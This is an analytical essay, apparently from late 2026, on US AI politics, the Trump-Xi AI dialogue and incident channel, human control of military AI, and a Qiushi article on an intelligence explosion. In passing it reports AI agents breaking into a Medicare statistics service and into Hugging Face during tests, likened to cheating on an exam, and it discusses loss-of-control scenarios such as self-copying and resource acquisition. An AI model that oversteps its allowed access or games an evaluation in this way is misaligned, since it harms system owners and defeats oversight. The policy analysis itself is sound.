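The timing fits the laboratory leaders better. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Trump dismissed the call when it came, but then he had several AI executives to lunch, and within about two weeks he had announced the task force and RT had published his first "too super" remark. Their conversation over lunch might explain the change, but the known result of the meeting is evidence against this. It was the voluntary accord, under which the companies would effectively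 police themselves, as Associated Press put it, and it gave Trump something to show anxious voters without any law.

Voters were anxious about AI. The title of AP-NORC's October poll report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), gives its main finding. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which relies on a count by CNBC. Opponents' reasons included utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are poor evidence of fear of superintelligence, though a politician might still read them that way.

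Trump did not act as if he thought AI had lost his party the election. According to Rosenberg, he noted that he had not been on the ballot, blamed other Republicans for failing to pass what he wanted, and said a statement in which Vice President JD Vance blamed the Iran war was "very accurate". He defended data centres in the same session. His advisers may still have seen the polls and suggested milder language, since he would lose nothing by using it.

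Other advisers were pushing in the opposite direction. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a plan for legislation that included outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The objection has some force, since start-ups often can't afford the compliance departments that large laboratories can. It doesn't explain why Trump softened his tone, but it may help explain why he didn't follow up with action.

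### Admitting a danger and accepting limits

Someone who thinks AI may become too powerful has reason to support binding limits only if they also think that the danger is close enough to outweigh the drawbacks of limits, that companies won't deal with it voluntarily, that officials can write a rule that covers the dangerous systems, and that rivals abroad won't build what Americans are forbidden to build. Trump plainly rejects the last of these beliefs. Without it, the same fear becomes a reason to build AI faster. Scientists on the Manhattan Project hurried to build the atomic bomb because they thought it terrible and expected Germany to get it first.

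Trump doesn't commit himself to anything new by saying that he doesn't mind guardrails either, because he could mean only the September accord, which companies have already signed voluntarily. Amodei's much stricter plan would have required risk assessments by law, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and made companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

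Trump is willing to use state power on AI companies when he thinks that this strengthens the American position. His threat to tax data centres abroad would, if he carried it out, be a far harsher intervention than most safety rules. So supporters of binding limits would probably get further by persuading him that a safety rule protects the American lead than by repeating that the danger is real, which he has half admitted. They would need him to sign a bill, or at least to support one publicly. On 20 November he said again that he was prepared to use his veto against the new majority. Rosenberg reports possible cooperation on health care, tax incentives for film and television, and immigration. AI is not among these subjects, although Trump had told CBS less than two weeks earlier that he was open to working with Democrats on it.

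Such remarks can still matter, more for their effect on other people's behaviour than for what they show about Trump's own beliefs. *Follow the Leader?*, by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz (2012), found that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. A Republican who supports a safety bill is contradicting the party's leader while Trump calls the danger a hoax, but can quote him once he has said that AI may be too super. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, needs colleagues who feel free to vote for it, and a joke from the president may be enough for some of them. Officials on the task force could cite it too, if they wanted to spend time on the risks of advanced systems.

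A president's words have also prepared the way for binding agreements before. Ronald Reagan said in his 1984 State of the Union address that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put the same sentence into their joint statement at Geneva in November 1985, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The sentence gave negotiators on both sides a principle that their leaders had endorsed in public, though it did not cause the treaty. But Reagan repeated it for years, almost unchanged, and his government was already negotiating over weapons that inspectors could count. Trump has made his remark once or twice, as a joke, and has not identified anything for inspectors to count.

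## What Trump and Xi agreed about guardrails

Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI was a subject each time. Both governments confirm that in September they agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails", but the word "guardrails" does not appear in China's record of the Shenzhen meeting, and American officials have described only one item in any detail.

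### Beijing in May

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first by a US president in nine years. He and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Four months later, sales of the advanced American chips that Washington had licensed for China were still stalled.

The visit did give the two governments a slogan. The first agreement listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) is that the countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials have since presented the AI talks as part of this relationship. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing,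 and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, specialists were more doubtful about the new channels for consultation.

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign of weakness. They argued that Washington feared it was losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference four days earlier. By mid-September, each country saw the other as the problem, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

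### Washington in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first concrete proposal on Sunday 20 September, when he met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. He suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

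Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit, 24 September. He said that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House that day, Xi publicly urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

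The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists two results on AI from the summit. The countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the fact sheet was published, the summit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described it that way.

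China confirmed both, though it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work is separate from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident might require both.

Three days later, on 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He evidently did not consider a warning channel a form of governing AI.

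### How the channel would work

The AI safety channel is a direct line for one government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models, so that an accident isn't mistaken for an attack. It does not oblige anyone to build AI differently.

Neither government has said who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session of the dialogue took place within the regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent leads those consultations for the United States and He Lifeng leads them for China. Both can reach their presidents, but neither the Treasury nor a trade delegation normally investigates computer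 intrusions.

The missing details would matter if an American AI model entered a Chinese government system without permission. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the ministry's engineers would have seen an intrusion from an American company and might have suspected American intelligence.

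For an alert to help, OpenAI would have to notice what its model had done and inform Washington. Officials there would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report, and find the right person in Beijing. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them. A warning would be fairly convincing if it came before the ministry found the intrusion, but would sound like an excuse if it came a week afterwards.

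EconoTimes summarises a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Christopher LaRoche, who cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. He argues, however, that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such criteria down in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. AI incidents are harder to define, because they range from a leaked password to an attack on a power grid.

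It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue's November session took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. IANS thought in September that the promised exchange probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's statement on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue fits this reading. If so, the two governments may regard the session as held, although an hour between presidents is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion for 23 November on how the dialogue and the channel were moving forward, so their progress was still an open question after the summit.

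### What each side said about Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It also covered trade, Taiwan, drugs and online fraud, so the leaders can't have spent long on AI. Four accounts of what they said about AI appeared within two days.

China published its readout, a government's own summary of a diplomatic meeting, first, on the afternoon of 19 November. The state news agency Xinhua carried it in Chinese as *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). It includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese word for "safety" here, 安全, also means "security", so the risks could include hacking and espionage as well as accidents.

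Xi's sentence is a proposal. The readout describes agreements with the phrase "the two sides agreed", which it uses for an action plan on the relationship as a whole but not for anything about AI. The readout doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

In the Chinese readout, however, Trump calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能, the literal translation of "super intelligence". Xi's own sentence uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. A Chinese reader who had not heard that Trump had renamed AI might conclude that he had proposed working with China on superintelligence. The shorter official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits Trump's line but keeps Xi's sentence about human control.

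Later the same day, Trump reportedly told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an English summary of the news, adds that the two men discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into what it means. Because "super intelligence" can mean either all AI or something nobody has built, the presidents may have been talking about different things. The word "minimum" suggests that Trump had modest guardrails in mind.

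On 20 November, after returning to Washington, Trump said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He had dropped "minimum" and added "joint", which makes the commitment sound mutual, but "going to do" puts it in the future. Trump did not identify an existing guardrail in either statement.

Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview the same day. He said the presidents had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Ten days earlier, he had told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation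 and competition* (2026).

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing dialogue on AI | Confirmed in September | Confirmed in September, under a different name |
| Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed in September | Confirmed in September |
| Keeping AI under human control | An aim of the dialogue, according to Bessent | Proposed by Xi |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Expected by Bessent | Not listed in the public summary |
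| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Claimed by Trump | Absent from the readout |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Claimed by Bessent | Absent from the readout |
| Cooperation in "super intelligence" | Not among the results Trump or Bessent described | Attributed to Trump, in the Chinese version only |

The omission from the readout doesn't amount to a denial, since governments leave out points they consider minor or don't want to answer questions about. Xi's phrase about human control is also broad enough to include weapons. Bessent may have been describing something Xi said in the meeting, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific pledge. Either way, the United States could not easily hold China to a promise that only Americans have published.

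### Guardrails, regulations, treaties and confidence-building measures

"Guardrails" could refer to regulations, treaties or confidence-building measures. A regulation binds companies or people within a country, and the authorities can punish those who break it. A treaty binds states under international law, and may limit what they can build or include inspections. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's behaviour easier to predict or interpret, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, without changing either side's weapons or technology.

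The AI incident channel is a confidence-building measure. An exchange of testing methods would be one too, as long as neither government required companies to use them. The exchange might lead to regulation later, because officials who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities are better able to write a law about them. But nothing Trump or Bessent described in November would force a company in either country to change a model.

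The military pledge, as Bessent described it, is harder to classify because it would limit what the two armed forces do, which a hotline would not, yet nobody has mentioned a written text, inspections or a penalty. It is best described as a political commitment, a promise about conduct that has no legal force. Such a promise can work as a confidence-building measure if each side believes it. A Chinese commander who trusts that a person approves every major American attack has less reason to fear that a faulty program will start one.

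### Humans in military decisions

Bessent gave more than one version of the military pledge in one interview, and they would have very different effects. The broadest version requires humans to take part in any military decision that AI makes. A narrower one says AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

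The US Navy's Phalanx system, an automatic gun mounted on ships, can detect an incoming missile, decide that it is a threat and fire without waiting for a sailor's approval, which might take too long. If its software counts as AI, the broadest version of the pledge would forbid this mode, which the Navy has had for decades. The narrower versions would allow it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. A swarm of attack drones is more worrying, because a general could order an offensive and leave the drones to choose their own targets. A human would then have been involved in launching the operation, but perhaps in none of the decisions to kill.

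"Involved" could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a person watches a screen and can stop the system. An officer who must review hundreds of proposed targets in an hour is involved only formally.

Existing policies suggest that both governments would prefer a loose reading. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it was concerned about fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Under that definition, a drone with an off switch is not fully autonomous, however little its operator does. Both countries could therefore accept Bessent's narrowest wording without cancelling a weapons programme.

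Joe Biden and Xi made a more precise commitment on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima during the APEC summit. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts of the meeting. It was not a treaty either, and it provided for no inspections. But it was easy to understand and accept because it covered only one kind of decision, which very few people can make and which neither government had shown any wish to hand to a machine.

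Bessent's version would extend the principle to conventional war. This is more ambitious, because both armed forces have the most to gain from automating conventional weapons. A drone that can act without instructions keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Compliance would also be nearly impossible to verify, since a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. The 2024 statement is narrower but better established, because China has publicly endorsed it. If Beijing published Bessent's pledge in its own words, the new pledge would become the more important of the two.

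### Rejecting global rules, accepting joint guardrails

Trump rejected international regulation of AI and announced guardrails with China within about a day. In a speech to APEC leaders before he met Xi, he vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said, "We have to watch it, we have to be careful". He had said much the same in October, when he first spoke of AI becoming "too super". By the end of the day he was talking about minimum guardrails. The summary of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

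The two positions are compatible as long as the guardrails are only confidence-building measures, because Trump objects to rules on what American companies may build. He can also drop a bilateral promise more easily than a global regime, and he doesn't have to share the credit for it.

Guardrails would conflict with Trump's vow to block global regulation if they came to mean limits on training or releasing models. Suppose the two presidents agreed that no company should release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. To keep the promise, the United States would have to regulate companies, with a test, an agency to run it and a penalty for ignoring the result. Companies in other countries could still release such a model, so Washington and Beijing would soon want everyone else to join, which would be close to global regulation.

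Trump's November remarks are harder to reconcile with what he said in September, when he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was and thought that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies. He may have changed his mind, perhaps for the political reasons that could also explain his milder tone at home. More likely, he had found a new name for an existing arrangement. Apart from the military pledge, everything American officials described around the Shenzhen summit was already in the September agreement or on the agenda for carrying it out.

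Xi's language changed less. He called for human control of AI in September and again in November. Trump shares that phrase, but he accepts bilateral talks and rejects global governance of AI, while China wants both. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026).

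### Chips and the rivalry

On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also apply to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. The older controls concentrated on shipments of hardware, so a company in Beijing could train a model on rented American chips in another country without importing any. Bessent said after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed". He described the H200, which is in Nvidia's second tier, as the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

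Chinese officials also faced questions that Monday about a supply-chain agreement for AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common property of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles or draw ideological lines in the field, China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). The same day, the Party journal *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion.

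This may give Xi a second motive for calling for coordination. If the two powers must manage AI together as a shared danger, it is harder for one to justify denying the other the means to develop it. Safety talks also give Chinese officials a regular opportunity to raise the controls, even though the American side kept the controls off the agenda in September. Xi's words alone may not show whether his government cares about safety or only wants more chips.

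But the timing is some evidence that Xi wasn't only bargaining. Washington tightened the controls on Monday, and on Thursday he still proposed cooperation on safety. Neither published version of his remarks makes that cooperation conditional on chips. China may also want the permitted chips less than Americans assume. Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He had reason to play down the effect of American policy, but Chinese commentators had predicted in July that more curbs would push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Xi may care about both chips and safety, and his words alone don't show which matters more to him.

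Bessent denied that the rivalry affects the military agreement, saying that requiring a human to be involved in a major operation had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. If American officials regard Chinese AI as a threat in itself, they will be reluctant to share anything that might improve it, including some of what they know about making AI safe.

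Analysts mostly expect only narrow cooperation despite the rivalry. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested in EconoTimes that the countries might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even those. The experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was easier to start building trust on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

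Their caution is more convincing for some measures than for others. Rivalry is the reason for having an incident channel. A government whose model has broken into a rival's network benefits from explaining itself before the rival retaliates, even if it distrusts that rival. The caution is more convincing for sharing test results, because a test that shows what a model can do wrong also reveals its capabilities. Competition threatens the military pledge most, since each side could gain by breaking it and neither could easily catch the other. The chip restrictions probably do little damage to the channel, but they make Chinese officials less likely to offer information about their models, especially if it might reveal which chips they used.

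### After the summit

By 28 November, the two governments had not explained how humans would stay in charge of military AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). They also had not publicly settled who would staff the incident channel or what threshold would trigger an alert.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They also need to settle tariff reductions and extend a trade truce before it expires on 10 January 2027, so AI will again be only one of several topics. Meanwhile, their officials are supposed to be drafting the action plan for "strategic stability" that both presidents endorsed in Shenzhen. That plan would be a natural place for an agreed sentence on military AI.

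## The Qiushi article on an intelligence explosion

The Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an article on 16 November 2026 about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). According to jacquesthibs, it warns that in such an explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is a much starker warning than Xi's call in Shenzhen three days later for AI to stay under human control. The article's title, author and recommendations are unconfirmed, but it doesn't call for slowing AI down.

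### What the warning claims and omits

The warning applies only if AI goes through an intelligence explosion, and even then AI *could* develop unwelcome goals, which leaves open how likely that is. "At odds with human expectations" is milder than "hostile". A program that finds a way to cheat on a test has done something its makers didn't expect, and most surprises of that kind are harmless. The passage is unusual because it mentions human survival, while Chinese officials who discuss the risks of AI more often talk about fraud, false information, cyberattacks or political stability.

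Americans who warn of an intelligence explosion usually want to delay it. Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is near and whether to slow or pause AI to prevent an explosion.

Chinese commentators had already accepted the danger without drawing that conclusion. In a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was certainly not the answer. In an August essay for the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* ("Let the swift horse of AI run fast and steady"), Chen Boliang and Li Minrong (2026) gave a reason, describing AI as a winner-takes-all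 contest in which a country that is one step slow may lose the initiative. Trump argues for light guardrails on much the same grounds.

Xi (2026) had set out the official remedy in July, in his keynote speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Party writers have repeated this list since, so the *Qiushi* article probably recommends something similar. Such measures could include strict rules for particular systems, but they rest on the assumption that development continues and that officials can keep up with it.

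### "Explosion" or "burst"

The Chinese word 爆炸 is closer to the English "explosion" than 爆发 is. Chinese writers use 爆炸 for a bomb going off and for an "information explosion". They use 爆发 for a volcano's eruption, the outbreak of a war, or a sudden burst of energy or activity. Chinese writers on AI use both 智能爆炸 and 智能爆发 for "intelligence explosion", so *Qiushi* may have meant exactly that. But jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst".

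Party journals do use 爆发 in the looser way. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("What we need more as AI grows stronger") is a set of three essays that *Qiushi*'s sister journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, published in June. One of the writers, Yang Jianlei, refers to the 爆发 of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He means its rapid rise, which human researchers achieved with better chips and more data.

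If *Qiushi* meant an explosion in the technical sense, the danger comes from AI that improves AI. Officials could watch for it by measuring how much of AI companies' research is done by AI. The warning would not apply if companies never automated that research, or if automation brought smaller and smaller gains.

If the journal meant only a burst, any period of very fast progress would meet the warning's condition, including one driven by bigger data centres and more engineers. On this reading the condition may already be met, since Xi said in July that AI innovation had entered an unprecedentedly active period. The looser translation makes the warning vaguer about the cause but more urgent. Under both readings, the warning is that AI might threaten human survival.

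"Explosion" is the likelier meaning, because the technical argument usually concludes with unwanted goals and a threat to survival. The argument had also been in the news seven weeks earlier, when the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. A Chinese author writing about AI risk that autumn had probably heard of it.

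### The argument since 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, introduced the idea in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

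Good starts from a machine that beats people at everything, but AI that is as good as people at AI research would be enough for the argument. Even this may be out of reach if research depends on a kind of originality that machines lack. In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the age of AI, our mental powers are more precious"), which *Qiushi* also published on 16 November, the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026) argues that machine learning can't produce a Newton or an Einstein, because it accepts the consensus even when the consensus is wrong. Zhou writes that if AI had existed in Galileo's time, it would have insisted that the sun goes round the earth and found Galileo guilty.

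This is a good objection to a system that only summarises existing writing. But a system that does AI research can change a training method, run it and measure whether the new model is better, whatever the experts believe. It can also make progress through many small improvements, none of which requires an Einstein. By the time Zhou's essay appeared, AI had solved major open problems in mathematics, which it could not have done by repeating a consensus.

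The argument also assumes that better AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. But research tends to get harder as a field matures. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate as it had in the early 1970s. AI research could go the same way, with each generation of models doing more research for a smaller gain.

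Defenders of the argument reply that the supply of researchers would grow much faster too. A country needs decades to train 18 times as many engineers, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has the chips, and the next model may be better at research and cheaper to run. That makes an explosion possible, but whether it happens depends on whether the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

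Physical limits might stop the process early even if the researchers were brilliant. Large training runs take weeks or months, and new chips require factories and electricity. Many Chinese scientists also think AI will need experience of the physical world to reach human level. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*, says they expect progress to come from robotics and interaction with the world more than from software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suspects that each country imagines the future it is best equipped for, since China has factories but too few advanced chips, while the United States has the chips but too few factories.

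Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, though, so a hardware shortage slows software progress but doesn't necessarily stop it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI never improves itself in a loop and computing power stops growing. If they are right, people could face most of the dangers of an intelligence explosion without one in Good's sense.

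An intelligence explosion would threaten people only if the improved systems also pursued goals that people don't want and people couldn't correct them. According to Zhong Yan's commentary, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the fear of such a threat largely a projection of human behaviour onto machines. Zhou likewise describes AI as a machine that people made for particular tasks, and doubts that it will ever be conscious.

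But a system can do harm without being conscious or wanting power for its own sake. Zhong Yan explains this with a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable AI with the single goal of making paperclips uses up more and more of the world's materials, land and energy. Zhong Yan applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, and compares them to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The incident is good evidence that AI can pursue an assigned task in ways nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that people will be unable to correct AI, because people discovered the intrusion within days.

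### Where is the explosion?

Sceptics can also ask for evidence that any of this has begun. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) tests each step from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment against the record of 2023 to 2025, and reaches a sceptical conclusion. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the study predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

In September, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that an explosion is not imminent, according to Smith's summary of the essay. This is a narrower claim than that an explosion can't happen, and someone could accept every step of Good's argument and still agree with Naam. But the narrower claim may be the one that matters to a government deciding what to do in the next year or two.

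A simple calculation shows why the evidence is hard to read. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *A* stand for AI capability, with today's level set at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*r*

The constant *c* sets the overall speed, and *r* determines how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every month. If *r* is less than 1, that percentage falls as AI improves, because problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. If *r* is more than 1, the percentage rises. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. In the table, *c* is set so that the first doubling always takes 12 months.

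| *r* | First three doublings | Capability after 2 years | Capability after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17 and 24 months | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 5.8 | 68 |

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so any number of doublings fits within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. In the formula, capability becomes infinite at that point, but a real system would run out of chips, power or useful ideas first. The formula can still show growth that keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

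After one year the three cases are identical, and after two years the fastest is less than twice as far along as the slowest. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring AI capability, so they could easily miss a difference of that size. So the lack of a visible explosion in 2026 is only weak evidence that none is coming, and a year or two of fast progress is only weak evidence that one has started.

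Smith describes the popular version of the idea as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it passes some threshold. Even at *r* = 1.5 the process takes more than three years, but most of the gain comes at the end. Capability is 68 times today's level after 36 months and more than 1,700 times after 40.

The value of *r* also affects whether China's preferred remedies would work. Suppose officials notice a danger after two years and need another year to investigate it and write a rule. In that year capability grows by half at *r* = 0.5 and doubles at *r* = 1, so the rule might still fit the systems in use. At *r* = 1.5 capability grows nearly twelvefold, and the rule would be out of date before anyone could enforce it. Monitoring and emergency response are reasonable protection against a gradual rise in AI's abilities, but an explosion would probably also require some way to delay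 the next model, which the *Qiushi* article doesn't ask for.

### How much authority the article has

*Qiushi* is the twice-monthly journal of the Party's Central Committee, so its editors would not print a claim that the leadership found unacceptable. But not every article is a statement of policy, and an article's weight depends on its author and form.

A speech by the top leader carries the most weight, because officials must study and act on it. In Shanghai in July, Xi said people must keep AI under their control and improve measures against loss of control in good time. He also compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run fast and steadily. Headlines across the Party press soon mentioned the horse.

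An editorial or a commentator's article gives the publication's view and usually explains what the leader has said. Two days after the speech, 求是网 (2026), *Qiushi*'s website, published a commentator's article under the byline "Qiushi website commentator". The commentator repeated the line about the horse, praised Chinese industry and listed algorithmic bias, narrow information diets and the misuse of data as risks, but did not list loss of control, which Xi had mentioned.

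Writers have more freedom to disagree with one another in signed essays. Zhou writes that he "personally" leans towards the view that AI can't be conscious, wording that would be out of place in an editorial. Chinese state media also often publish commentaries under collective pen names, which fall between the two, and "Zhong Yan" may be one of these names.

The November warning has no confirmed byline, so it is hard to say which kind of article it was. jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. That reading is sensible even if the article is an editorial, because an editorial on a new subject, with no speech behind it, commits the editors more than the government. If a scholar signed it, the warning commits them to even less. *Qiushi* published Zhou's reassuring essay on the same day, which suggests that the editors were allowing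 a debate.

A debate in such a journal can still influence policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy doesn't all come from Xi's pronouncements. Scholars and commentators also help to inspire and frame it, and the paper calls them the "world of ideas", a phrase it takes from the analyst Matt Sheehan. An official who wanted tighter checks on self-improving AI could now quote a Central Committee journal in support.

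### Earlier warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials had been writing about loss of control over AI for at least two years. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework included the possibility that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Framework 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its general principles. Neither version is law, but government bodies and companies use them as guidance.

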